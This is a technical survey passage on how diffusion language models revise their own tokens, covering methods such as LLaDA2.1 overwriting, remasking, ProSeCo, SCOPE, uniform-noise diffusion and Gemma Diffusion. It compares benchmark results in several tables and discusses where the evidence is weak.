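*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) measures how strongly one visible word can affect another. It tests LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model that overwrites its own tokens, on a sentence with two gaps: "I went to ___ and visited the ___ Tower." The model gives "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97 in the second gap when the first contains "France", 0.82 when it contains a mask, and 0.33 when it contains "banana". When the first gap contains "Japan", the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.91. Plausible errors are harder to remove than nonsense because the model can complete the sentence coherently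 around them. If "Japan" was the mistake, the model will probably write "Tokyo" next, and "Japan" will then look right.

Overwriting also needs a good replacement. In "He felt very purple", the model gives "purple" a probability of about 0.00002, so the error is obvious. But it gives "sad" only 0.12 and "happy" 0.11, so a rule that overwrites only when the new token's probability is above 0.5 leaves "purple" in place. A rule based on the old token's probability would remask it.

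Sometimes a replacement comes too early. In another of Yao's examples, the correct answer is 857, and the model has written the 8 while the other two digits are still masked. The overwriting rule changes the 8 to a 6, which then has a probability of 0.64, and the answer becomes 657. When the sampler remasks the 8 instead, the model fills in the 5 and the 7 first and then predicts 8 again, with a probability of 0.94.

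### Earlier text editors

Overwriting is older than the current masked diffusion models. SUNDAE, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, uses no masks. Its training replaces some tokens of a text with random ones, runs the network on the damaged text, and then runs it again on its own output. Both times, the network is trained to recover the original text. During generation, every pass can change any token.

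Overwriting a token and returning it to a mask both keep the number of positions fixed, so neither can easily add a missing word. The Levenshtein Transformer (Gu and colleagues, 2019) can add words because it repeatedly deletes tokens, inserts placeholders and fills them in. Edit Flows (Havasi and colleagues, 2025) generates text by inserting, deleting and replacing tokens, each at a learned rate.

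### LLaDA2.1: write quickly, then overwrite

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) brought overwriting to large models, with 16 billion (mini) and 100 billion (flash) parameters. The models generate text in blocks from left to right.

Training masks some tokens in each text and replaces some of the others with random tokens from the vocabulary. *Don't Commit Alone* (2026) splits the loss into three parts, for masked positions, wrong visible tokens and correct visible tokens. The target is always the original token. The network therefore learns to fill masks, replace wrong tokens and leave correct ones alone, whereas the original LLaDA learned only to fill masks. Uniform-noise diffusion uses random replacement as its only noise, but LLaDA2.1 still starts from masks.

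During generation, each pass applies two thresholds:

- At a masked position, the sampler writes the top token if its probability exceeds τ_mask.
- At a visible position, the sampler overwrites the token if the top token is a different one and its probability exceeds τ_edit.

Suppose a pass over "She sell" gives "sells" a probability of 0.8, and the threshold τ_edit is 0.5. The sampler changes "sell" to "sells" immediately, while WINO would first leave the verb masked for a step. According to *Beyond Block Boundaries* (2026), once a block has no masks left, the model runs up to 16 more passes that only overwrite tokens, stopping early if nothing changes. The block is then final unless the user turns on an option to edit earlier blocks.

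The two modes differ in their thresholds. Quality mode sets τ_mask high (0.7 by default for the mini model, with τ_edit at 0.5). Speed mode lowers τ_mask, so each pass writes more tokens and overwriting has more mistakes to repair. The averages over 33 benchmarks are:

| Model | Mini: score | Mini: tokens per pass | Flash: score | Flash: tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0, no overwriting | 63.39 | 2.60 | 72.43 | 3.08 |
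| LLaDA2.1, quality mode | 63.90 | 3.12 | 73.54 | 3.64 |
| LLaDA2.1, speed mode | 62.07 | 5.34 | 72.34 | 5.93 |

Speed mode writes about twice as many tokens per pass as LLaDA2.0. It lowers the smaller model's score by 1.3 points and the larger one's by almost nothing on average, although scores on some tasks fall more. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the flash model's score fell from 41.58 to 37.11. Speed also depends on the kind of text. A compressed version of the flash model wrote 892 tokens per second on short programs and 248 on an instruction-following test. Bie and colleagues recommend quality mode for general chat and report that very low values of τ_mask can produce "stuttering", in which short phrases repeat.

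The table doesn't isolate the effect of overwriting, because LLaDA2.1 also had more training, including reinforcement learning. Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, tests the effect more cleanly by switching overwriting off in the finished mini model. Accuracy on GSM8K falls from 89.54% to 86.58%, and the number of passes per token rises from 0.262 to 0.283, so overwriting improves accuracy and saves a little time. This fits Bie and colleagues' observation that uncorrected errors make the model less confident about later tokens, so it writes fewer of them in each pass.

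### LLaDA2.2 adds insertion and deletion

The next release, inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, changed the rule. Its model card describes two new control tokens, DELETE and INSERT, and the reference list of *Diff Diffusion* (2026) dates the release's technical report to July 2026. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) gives the model's inference thresholds as 0.5 for writing and 0 for editing. With an editing threshold of 0, a visible token changes whenever the network's top prediction differs from it, however uncertain that prediction is.

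*Beyond Replacement* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called LED. If a draft leaves out one word, every later word in the block is one place too far left, and a model that can only replace tokens may have to rewrite them all. LED lets the network predict "delete" or "insert" at a visible position. "Delete" removes the token there, and "insert" puts a new mask in front of it. The sampler then trims the block to its fixed length or pads it with masks. Insertion is therefore a compromise between overwriting a token and returning it to a mask, since it keeps the visible token and leaves the new word for a later pass.

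Ordinary training texts contain no edit instructions, so LED derives them by lining up a draft with the correct text. It keeps the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, and labels the remaining draft tokens for replacement or deletion. If the draft is "She sells apples here" and the correct text is "She sells fresh apples here", all four draft words match and "apples" gets the label "insert", which puts a mask before it. The next draft is "She sells (mask) apples here".

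Wang, Gong and colleagues trained two models from the base version of LLaDA2.1-mini on the same 745,000 examples, one with LED and one with replacement only. LED raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 54.86 to 57.10, and the tokens per pass from 6.14 to 7.05. Scores rose on seven benchmarks and fell on five. The gain was much larger, from 27.52 to 47.19, when the sampler filled a whole block in one pass and relied on editing for everything after that. But LED also trains the model on drafts that contain its own mistakes, so insertion and deletion may not account for all of the improvement.

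### ProSeCo: correcting a complete draft

Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, also train a model on its own mistakes. Their method, ProSeCo, runs the network twice on each training text. The first run is ordinary training on a partly masked text. ProSeCo then takes the most likely token at every position, which gives a complete draft, and runs the same network on the draft. With LLaDA's masking schedule, the loss is

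−(1/t) · [Σ log p(original token at i | draft) + Σ log p(original token at i | partly masked text)],

where the first sum runs over all positions and the second only over the masked ones. The second sum is LLaDA's usual loss. The first is the correction loss, which resembles SUNDAE's except that the draft comes from filling in masks.

During generation, ProSeCo alternates between writing and correcting:

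1. The sampler runs some ordinary steps, which leave the text partly masked.
2. It fills every remaining mask with the network's top prediction to get a complete draft.
3. It runs the network on the draft, replaces the draft with the new output, and repeats this a set number of times.
4. It overwrites the committed tokens with those in the final draft. The masked positions stay masked, and the last output of the network determines which of them to fill next.

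The user chooses how often to correct and how many passes to spend each time.

Even a perfect corrector of this kind would miss some "She sell" errors. In the earlier example with "New York" (0.4), "Los Angeles" (0.3) and "Los Alamos" (0.3), taking the top word at both positions gives the draft "Los York". This draft arises only when both words were masked, so it doesn't indicate which city was the original. The corrector learns to give "Los" a probability of 0.6 and "York" 0.4, and it writes "Los York" again. Remasking only "York" would solve the problem, because "Los" would then rule out "York". ProSeCo's gains therefore probably come mostly from other errors, which the network makes in one pass but can fix in a second pass given the full draft.

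Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of LLaDA on about 400 billion tokens, and compared ProSeCo with two other ways of training on the same data. The figures are percentages:

| Training and sampling | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.54 | 56.88 | 88.86 | 46.60 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, sampling with ReMDM | 56.10 | 50.00 | 88.48 | 46.22 |
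| Fine-tuning with masks and random tokens | 64.02 | 56.88 | 89.01 | 48.52 |
| ProSeCo, no correction while sampling | 69.51 | 57.41 | 91.36 | 51.98 |
| ProSeCo with correction | 72.56 | 69.31 | 92.19 | 55.06 |

On three of the four benchmarks, most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning appears before the sampler corrects anything. On the fourth, MBPP, most of it comes from the correction itself. Training on drafts evidently makes the model better at filling masks, perhaps because it becomes less sensitive to errors in the context. ProSeCo needs two passes per training step, but ordinary fine-tuning with twice as many steps still scored lower on all four benchmarks. Correction passes didn't help a model trained only with ordinary fine-tuning.

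ProSeCo scored highest with many correction passes. With fewer passes and four to eight tokens written per step, it was two to four times faster than the ordinary model writing one token per step, and at least as accurate.

ProSeCo also does well on web text, where Schiff and colleagues trained a small model from scratch and spent three of every four passes on correction. They report MAUVE scores of 0.295, 0.557 and 0.604 for ProSeCo with 128, 256 and 1,024 passes, compared with 0.118, 0.294 and 0.527 for PRISM. Kim and colleagues' own PRISM scores are higher for the two shorter runs (0.278 and 0.419), which would leave ProSeCo barely ahead at 128 passes.

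### Random errors in training, fluent errors in use

LLaDA2.1 learned to overwrite tokens by training on random errors, such as "banana" in place of "France". The errors in its own drafts are usually more plausible, such as "Japan". This mismatch seems to matter. In Schiff and colleagues' table, training a model on its own drafts beat training it on random tokens on every benchmark, although it also took more computation.

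Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, tries to correct the mismatch in LLaDA2.1-mini with a short round of extra training. A first pass fills in some of the masked positions of a training text with the model's own predictions. A second pass then trains the model on the result, so that it learns to replace the wrong predictions and keep the right ones. Random tokens make up only 5% of the filled positions. The training text was 50,000 English documents unrelated to the tests, and generation used the standard quality mode before and after:

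| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Overwrites per 100 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 82.33 | 87.80 | 4.26 | 1.73 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.37 | 84.00 | 2.69 | 1.78 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 43.71 | 44.59 | 4.51 | 2.57 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30.00 | 30.00 | 2.33 | 1.46 |

The retrained model overwrites less and is at least as accurate, so the original model probably makes many useless or harmful changes. On one factual question, the original model wrote 7,819 tokens of repeated corrections about ice hockey teams and never gave an answer. The retrained model correctly answered "Labrador" without overwriting any tokens.

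Most of the CMATH gain comes from correcting final answers that don't match the model's own working. In one problem, the original model correctly calculated 60 × 24 = 1440 and then gave the answer as 4440. The retrained model's answers are longer, however, and take 255 passes on average instead of 101. The experiment also lacked a control model trained on the same documents with random errors, so the gains may partly come from the additional training.

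### Models that copy their own errors

The original LLaDA never learned to overwrite tokens. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took positions where the model had confidently written a wrong token and ran it again with that token visible. Its top prediction was the same wrong token 70.1% of the time and the original token only 9.2% of the time. The researchers call this preservation bias.

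At each step of the D3IM sampler, the network predicts a token for every position, including those already filled, and the sampler ranks these predictions by probability. At step t of T, for a text of L tokens, it keeps the top L · t/T predictions and masks every other position. With 256 tokens and 64 steps, it keeps 4 predictions after the first step, 8 after the second, and so on. A token that has already been written can stay, return to a mask, or change directly to a different token. RemeDi ranks all positions similarly, but it always masks a token before changing it.

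D3IM made the original LLaDA worse, lowering its GSM8K accuracy from 55.3% to 48.0% with 64 passes. Yu and colleagues therefore added a short training procedure, SCOPE, which imitates the sampler:

1. Mask a random part of a text and let the model predict the masked tokens.
2. Write the 30% of these predictions with the highest probability into the text, including any that are wrong, and leave the other positions masked.
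3. Train the model to give the original token at both the written and the masked positions.

Half of the training is ordinary masking, so that the model can still fill masks. The whole procedure takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. Afterwards, the model kept its wrong token 17.0% of the time and recovered the original 50.2% of the time. With D3IM and 64 passes, its accuracy rose to 68.3% on GSM8K and to 29.3% on HumanEval, compared with 14.0% on HumanEval for the original model with the standard sampler. The same amount of ordinary training left GSM8K accuracy at 46.2% with D3IM, so the gain comes from training on the model's own errors.

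Because D3IM both overwrites and remasks, Yu and colleagues could switch each action off. They did so on 200 GSM8K problems, with 64 passes each:

| Sampler | Original LLaDA (%) | LLaDA after SCOPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Remasking only | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| Overwriting only | 39.5 | 64.0 |
| Both | 47.0 | 70.5 |

In a model that never learned to overwrite tokens, overwriting does severe damage, while remasking helps a little. The model usually copies its own tokens, but the original loss ignored visible positions, so there is little reason to trust the changes it does make there. In one problem, the sampler made 274 changes, mostly switching the same positions back and forth between words and line breaks. After SCOPE, overwriting is about as useful as remasking, and combining them works best, although the combination solved only nine more problems than remasking alone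 in a single run.

These gains start from a low baseline, because Yu and colleagues generate the whole answer as a single block with several tokens per step, and the standard sampler performs poorly in that setting. More passes reduce the advantage on some tasks. On MBPP, the new model with D3IM scored 36.6% with 256 passes, below the 39.2% of the original model with the standard sampler. SCOPE doesn't help every revision method, and it slightly lowered accuracy with ReMDM, which never overwrites tokens.

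### The two actions compared on LLaDA2.1

*Remask, Don't Replace* makes the most direct comparison, using a model trained to overwrite. Yao keeps LLaDA2.1-mini and its rule for filling masks, and changes only what happens to visible tokens. The method, token-to-mask refinement, remasks a visible token when its current probability falls below 0.7. It remasks each position at most three times and at most half of the eligible tokens in one step.

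To separate the action from the way of finding errors, Yao combined several detectors with both actions. The context-sensitivity detector comes from another method, CORE, and flags tokens whose probability changes most when the sampler hides parts of the context. Each cell gives accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, then the number of passes per token:

| Detector | Overwrite | Remask |
|---|---|---|
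| LLaDA2.1's rule (a different token has a probability above 0.5) | 89.54%, 0.262 | 89.76%, 0.267 |
| Low probability of the current token | 89.39%, 0.258 | 91.13%, 0.584 |
| Context sensitivity, checked every 8 steps | 87.11%, 0.496 | 88.86%, 0.457 |
| Context sensitivity, checked every 2 steps | 85.22%, 0.642 | 89.39%, 0.523 |

Remasking does better than overwriting in every row, but only by three problems with LLaDA2.1's own rule. The small difference makes sense because the rule flags a token only when the model already has a fairly confident replacement, which it will usually write after remasking too. The low-probability detector also flags tokens like "purple", which have no clear replacement yet.

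Remasking could help because it hides the wrong token or because it gives the context time to change. A further test with the low-probability detector separates these effects. Overwriting flagged tokens immediately gives 89.39%, masking and refilling them within the same step gives 89.99%, and leaving them masked for later steps gives 91.13%. The scores rise in the order expected if both effects are real, but the successive differences are 8 and 15 problems, and neither is statistically significant (p = 0.51 and 0.13).

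Compared with LLaDA2.1's own rule, the full method corrected 56 wrong answers but got 35 right ones wrong. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence for remasking is weaker than that figure suggests, because Yao chose the settings by searching over 53 configurations on the same problems.

This objection applies less to the results on other benchmarks, because Yao left the settings unchanged. Token-to-mask refinement raised scores on 15 of 17 benchmarks, including GSM8K, mostly by less than two points. The largest gain was on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, where it fixed eight programs and broke two. It also raised scores on all six benchmarks that Yao tried with the flash model, by 0.27 to 1.44 points.

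These gains take 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes. On GSM8K, the average time per answer rose from 0.92 to 1.99 seconds. Most of the masked tokens were refilled with the same token. When the sampler masked and refilled tokens within the same step, only 8.5% of them changed, and with a stricter threshold of 0.9 and delayed refilling, only 1.2% did. Yao also made LLaDA2.1's own rule use more passes by raising its threshold for writing tokens, but its accuracy levelled off below that of remasking on all five benchmarks tested.

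Using probability to choose which tokens to remask mainly saves compute. Random remasking reached 91.28% on GSM8K, slightly higher than the targeted method, but it needed 2.88 passes per token, about five times as many.

The advantage also depends on the model's training. Dream and the base version of LLaDA were not trained to correct visible tokens, and token-to-mask refinement barely changed their scores on GSM8K (−0.30 and +0.08 points). Their probabilities at visible positions are probably too unreliable to pick out errors. RemeDi, which was trained to remask, gained 0.76 points over its own sampler. When Yao made RemeDi overwrite the tokens it would normally remask, its accuracy fell from 86.28% to 67.02%.

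### The same change in two set-ups

*Targeted Remasking* tests the same change to LLaDA2.1-mini with more cautious settings. It remasks tokens with a probability below 0.3, and each position at most once. Its results differ from those of *Remask, Don't Replace* on several benchmarks. The last column gives Bie and colleagues' own scores for overwriting in quality mode:

| Benchmark | *Targeted Remasking*: overwrite, remask | *Remask, Don't Replace*: overwrite, remask | Bie and colleagues: overwrite |
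|---|---|---|---|
| CMATH | 82.33, 88.25 | 92.26, 92.35 | 94.99 |
| HumanEval+ | 64.00, 61.00 | 76.83, 80.49 | 82.93 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.01, 74.12 | 83.36, 84.47 | 83.18 |
| PIQA | 82.37, 81.94 | 80.90, 82.64 | 86.89 |

Only the gain on IFEval is the same in both papers. The large gain on CMATH almost disappears in *Remask, Don't Replace*, and the loss on HumanEval+ becomes a gain. The remasking settings may explain some of these differences, but not why overwriting alone, with the same model and thresholds, scores 10 points higher on CMATH in one paper than in the other. The two papers use different inference software, and their prompts or methods of extracting answers may also differ.

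The CMATH errors in *Targeted Remasking* support the same conclusion. Of the 194 wrong answers with overwriting, 155 had correct working but a damaged final number, such as 188 instead of 18. Remasking repaired 92 of these but damaged 30 answers that had been right. In the set-up of *Remask, Don't Replace*, overwriting gives only about 85 wrong answers of any kind, so many of the damaged numbers must come from something other than overwriting. The same doubt applies to the gain from training on self-generated errors, because it is measured from the same CMATH score of 82.33%.

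## Training with random-token noise, so that every token can change

LLaDA2.1 learned to overwrite tokens because its training mixed random tokens with masks. Uniform-noise diffusion corrupts text with random tokens alone. Its sampler starts from a sequence of random tokens and may change any token at any step, so it needs no separate rule for revision.

### The corruption step and its reverse

At time t, each position keeps its original token with probability α_t and otherwise gets a token drawn uniformly at random from the K tokens in the vocabulary. The draw sometimes returns the original token, so the total probability that a position holds its original token is α_t + (1 − α_t)/K.

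To run this backwards, the sampler needs the probability that a position held token v at the earlier time s, given that it holds z at time t and that the original was x. Bayes' rule gives

P(v at s | z, x) = P(v at s | x) · P(z at t | v at s) / P(z at t | x).

Every term comes from the corruption rule. P(v at s | x) is α_s + (1 − α_s)/K if v is the original token and (1 − α_s)/K if it isn't. The other two terms have the same form, with α_s replaced by α_t/α_s (the chance that a token survives from s to t) or by α_t. All three terms are positive before the last step, so any token can change into any other.

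Take a vocabulary of four words, "She", "They", "sell" and "sells", and the step used earlier, from α_t = 0.5 to α_s = 0.6. The original word is "sells". If the position now holds "sell", the three terms for changing it to "sells" are 0.7, 1/24 and 0.125, which gives 0.7 × (1/24) / 0.125 = 0.233. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

| Word after the step | If the current word is "sell" | If the current word is "sells" |
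|---|---|---|
| sells | 0.233 | 0.980 |
| sell | 0.700 | 0.007 |
| She | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| They | 0.033 | 0.007 |

The sampler keeps the wrong word with probability 0.70 and the right one with probability 0.98. It swaps one wrong word for another with probability 0.07, because random draws should still account for 40% of the positions at time s. With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a right token almost never changes, and a wrong one becomes right with probability 0.2. A masked model replaces a mask with a token with the same probability in this step.

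### Random noise is harder to learn from

A uniform-noise model has to infer from the text itself which tokens are noise, whereas a masked model's input marks the blank positions. At the start of generation, nearly all the tokens are noise.

This has usually cost accuracy. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues (2025) compare small models by their perplexity on held-out text, which is lower when the model finds real text less surprising. The diffusion figures are upper bounds:

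| Model | One Billion Words | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| Masked diffusion | 27.0 | 23.2 |
| SEDD, uniform noise | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| UDLM, uniform noise | 31.3 | 27.4 |
| Duo, uniform noise | 29.9 | 25.2 |

The paper's own model, Duo, is based on a link between random tokens and the noise used in image diffusion. A token can be written as a list of K numbers, with 1 for the token itself and 0 for every other token. If you scale these numbers down, add normally distributed noise to each, and pick the token with the largest result, that token has exactly the distribution that uniform noise would produce at some level α_t. For the first half of training, Duo gives the network a softened version of this choice, which preserves more of the original signal and makes the task easier.

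Duo had lower perplexity than the left-to-right model on three of the seven datasets that the models had not trained on. The masked model also beat the left-to-right model on those three, by a larger margin, so this is not an advantage of uniform noise.

Duo does better when there are few steps. Its distillation method trains a student network to predict from a noisier text what a teacher predicts from a cleaner one, so that the student can take larger steps. The method makes these pairs of texts by fixing the random numbers and gradually raising the weight of the original token. Each position changes at most once, because it holds one random token until the original has the largest number and then keeps the original. The student therefore never trains on a right token turning wrong or on one wrong token replacing another.

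The distilled model matched its parent's 1,024-step generative perplexity in 16 steps. It did better than a distilled masked model with up to 32 steps, but worse with more. Sahoo, Deschenaux and colleagues attribute the advantage at low step counts to the model's ability to correct tokens it wrote at the same time.

### What the network should predict

*Uniform Diffusion Models Revisited* (Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the accuracy gap to a confusion between two predictions of the original token at a position. The leave-one-out prediction uses only the tokens at other positions, while the ordinary prediction also uses the token currently at that position. The two are the same at a masked position, but they differ with random noise because the current token may well be the original.

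To get from the leave-one-out prediction to the ordinary one, multiply the probability of the current token by

1 + Kα_t / (1 − α_t)

and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the four-word example, the factor is 5. Suppose the context alone gives "sells" a probability of 0.9 and "sell" 0.1. If the position holds "sell", the ordinary prediction is 0.64 for "sells" and 0.36 for "sell".

Samplers commonly put the network's prediction into the reverse formula in place of the unknown original. The formula already accounts for the current token through P(z at t | v at s), so it needs the leave-one-out prediction. With the leave-one-out prediction, "sell" changes to "sells" with the correct probability, 0.15. Using the ordinary prediction counts the evidence from the current token twice and lowers the probability to 0.07, so the sampler corrects the error too rarely.

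The leave-one-out prediction minimizes the standard training loss for such samplers, a bound on the likelihood, while the ordinary prediction minimizes the simpler cross-entropy loss. Because the conversion between the two predictions is exact, one can train with either loss and convert the result. Gourevitch and colleagues found that networks set up to output the leave-one-out prediction generated better text with every loss and sampler they tried. They also rewrote uniform-noise diffusion as a series of operations like those of masked diffusion, without changing the probabilities of the noisy texts. That version matched or slightly surpassed masked models. They conclude that masked models' lead comes mainly from how the prediction is set up and sampled, and much less from the masks.

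Training on random errors teaches a model to trust its own plausible mistakes, and the conversion factor can also be used to calculate how strongly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and half the text intact, the factor is about 50,000. Even if the context gives "sell" a probability of only 0.001, a perfect denoiser that finds "sell" in the text assigns a probability of 0.98 to it being the original token.

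### Gibbs correctors

Gibbs sampling, an old statistical method, redraws one variable at a time given all the others. *From Scores to Gibbs Correctors* (Liang, Shroff and Liang, 2026) applies it to uniform-noise models. After each ordinary step, the paper's sampler, GADD, picks a position, computes the distribution of the token there given all the other tokens at the current noise level, and draws a new token from that distribution. It repeats this a set number of times. A trained model supplies the necessary probabilities, so GADD needs no further training.

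In "She sell", redrawing the second word would almost always give "sells", and redrawing the first would give "They". GADD changes one position at a time, so it can't change both words at once and create a new mismatch, "They sells".

Their main result concerns the number of steps needed to bring the distribution of generated texts within a distance ε of the right one. For a text of d tokens, it grows like

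log²(d/ε²) / ρ,

where ρ measures how quickly the redraws forget their starting point. For 1,000 tokens, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles this number. The best earlier bounds grow like 1/ε, so they increase tenfold.

The value of ρ is typically around 1/d for well-behaved distributions, so a long text already needs thousands of redraws, each with its own forward pass. It can be far smaller if good texts are isolated from each other. For example, when little noise is left, the sampler can hardly turn "She sells" into "They sell" by redrawing one word at a time, because it would have to pass through an ungrammatical phrase. The result also assumes that the network's predictions are accurate on the texts the sampler visits. In tests on text and music, GADD still gave better samples than ordinary steps or Campbell and colleagues' corrector with the same number of forward passes.

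### Mixing masks and random tokens

*Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (GIDD, 2025) proposes training a model on both masks and random tokens. At any given time in the noising process, each position holds a mask, the original token or a random one. Halfway through, for example, 50% of positions might hold masks, 40% original tokens and 10% random ones. Generation starts from masks, so the model still mostly fills in blanks. But because the loss covers every position, the model also learns to replace wrong visible tokens.

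GIDD's reverse process can turn a visible token back into a mask. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this step in a model called SCDD. SCDD uses the same mixture of noise, but its forward process never turns a mask back into a token, so its reverse process never remasks. Under the reverse formula above, a visible token can only stay the same or change directly into another token, so each correction takes one fewer step.

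They retrained all the models at the same small scale on OpenWebText. The figures are generative perplexities, and the variety of the texts was similar for GIDD and SCDD:

| Model | 32 steps | 128 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, no revision | 169.9 | 104.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked, with ReMDM | 166.3 | 95.9 | 68.3 |
| GIDD, up to 10% random tokens | 82.1 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| SCDD, up to 20% random tokens | 74.5 | 60.7 | 55.7 |

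In short runs, most of the gain comes from training on random tokens, and dropping the remasking step adds a smaller gain. Remasking can do as well if it is given more steps. On the One Billion Words data, ReMDM scored 96.8 with 256 steps, compared with 102.6 for SCDD (lower is better).

Models trained with the mixture assign lower likelihood to held-out text. On OpenWebText, perplexity was 24.7 for the masked model, 31.5 for the better GIDD model and 28.4 for SCDD with up to 10% random tokens. SCDD's perplexity was 32.5 with up to 20% random tokens, the setting that generated the best text. The mixed models also scored lower than the masked one on five of seven common-sense tests, although these tests use likelihoods and don't let the model revise.

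SCDD made about 0.7 corrections per position over a run, compared with 0.4 for GIDD. To check whether these corrections are useful, Wang, Wang and colleagues put random tokens into real texts and ran a single step. SCDD changed almost all of the planted errors and restored the original token in 64% to 69% of cases. Generative perplexity fell from 154.8 to 25.5 with 50 errors per text, but rose from 22.0 to 23.8 with five. The step must have replaced some tokens with worse ones, so running it on a nearly correct text can do harm. When the language model GPT-5.4 compared texts that SCDD and GIDD had restored from heavy corruption, it chose SCDD's in 52% to 61% of cases, and the difference was statistically significant only with 512 or more steps.

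### Adding random tokens after pretraining

A masked model can learn from the mixture in a short round of extra training. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) mask part of each text, then replace each remaining token with a random wrong one with probability 0.1. The loss covers the masked and replaced tokens, but not the unchanged ones. During generation, the model remasks visible tokens to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 or less and predicts them again, rather than overwriting them directly.

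Their benchmark consists of working programs with one to five tokens changed, such as a plus sign turned into a minus sign, and includes only programs that then fail their tests. Existing masked models are poor at finding these errors. When a program had one wrong token, LLaDA assigned it the lowest probability of any token in the program only 18% of the time, and Dream only 9%. Dream repaired 77.6% of these programs after one round of remasking but only 73.2% after four, so the later rounds broke some programs.

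After 2,000 training steps with the mixture, a 0.5-billion-parameter code model repaired more programs than the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, regardless of the number of errors or rounds. The advantage shrank when the planted errors were plausible predictions from the original model. The larger LLaDA also got better at repairing programs, but neither kind of fine-tuning made it better at writing them from scratch.

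When they also trained the model on correct visible tokens, extra rounds of remasking stopped helping, a finding that goes against the design of GIDD. The conversion factor may explain this. A model that trains on all visible tokens learns that a plausible token is nearly always the original, so it gives that token a high probability. If the loss covers only replaced tokens, copying the visible token is always wrong, so the model does best by predicting from the context, which brings its output close to the leave-one-out probability. That output is a better guide to which tokens to remask. But GIDD and SCDD change tokens directly, so they also need to learn when to leave a token alone.

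### Uniform noise in large models

In late 2026, masking was still more common than random-token noise. In their October survey, Kuleshov and colleagues write that masked models typically train faster and reach better perplexity, while uniform-noise models sample faster and are easier to steer towards a desired property.

In *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why uniform noise had been hard to scale up. The first is the loss, which trains the network to match the whole reverse step, including the chance of moving to another random token. They calculate that the right token gets only half of the target probability on average. Their model, LUDI, uses a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the right token and lowers that of the current wrong one.

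The second reason is that a uniform-noise model receives the overall noise level of the text but no indication of which tokens are settled. In a mathematics problem, it may revise an equation and its solution together, so that neither is a firm basis for the other. LUDI therefore gives the network a separate noise level for each position. Once the model's confidence in a token is high enough, the sampler sets that token's noise level to zero and treats the token as fixed context.

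A 7-billion-parameter version of LUDI, started from a left-to-right model, writes about three tokens per step with comparable accuracy and is competitive with masked models. But LUDI achieves this by restoring much of what masks provide. The network again learns which positions are settled, and the sampler commits confident tokens much as a masked model does. The results are good evidence that uniform noise can scale, but weaker evidence that free revision helps.

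Google's Gemma Diffusion, released as DiffusionGemma, is a more direct case. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it has 25.2 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.8 billion for any one token, and it began as the left-to-right model Gemma 4. It writes blocks of 256 tokens, each starting from random tokens. At every step, its sampler does the following:

1. It runs the network and draws a new token for every position.
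2. It ranks the positions by entropy and accepts the new tokens from the most certain position onwards, until the entropies add up to about 0.1.
3. It fills all the other positions with fresh random tokens, even if they held an accepted token one step earlier.

This is closer to remasking, with random tokens in place of masks, than to the reverse formula above. The network also receives its own predictions from the previous step, which probably helps it distinguish accepted tokens from filler. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes the rule more loosely, as replacing a token with a random one when the token's probability drops below a threshold.

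The model was asked to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before the working. Its leading answer was first −1, then −15, and it settled on the correct −25 once it had drafted the working. Gemma 4 wrote −1 and had to correct itself at the end. The model can revise tokens only within the current block, and earlier blocks are final.

The model needs about 12 steps per block and writes roughly 20 tokens per pass. Its scores are lower than those of the model it came from. All the figures below are percentages except the speeds, and the last column is LLaDA2.1 flash in speed mode:

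| Benchmark | Gemma Diffusion | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 | LLaDA2.1 flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 68.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 45.0 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 375 |

In the second column, the same network is more accurate when it writes one token at a time without revising anything, so revision does not fully make up for the errors of writing 20 tokens at once. The comparison with LLaDA2.1 is less reliable. A GSM8K score of 45.0% is hard to believe for a model with 100 billion parameters when the 16-billion version scored 89.54% in Yao's tests, and the difference probably comes from the set-up. Google also trained Gemma Diffusion with reinforcement learning and distillation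 to use few steps, and did not report a masked version with the same training, so the effect of the noise itself is unknown.

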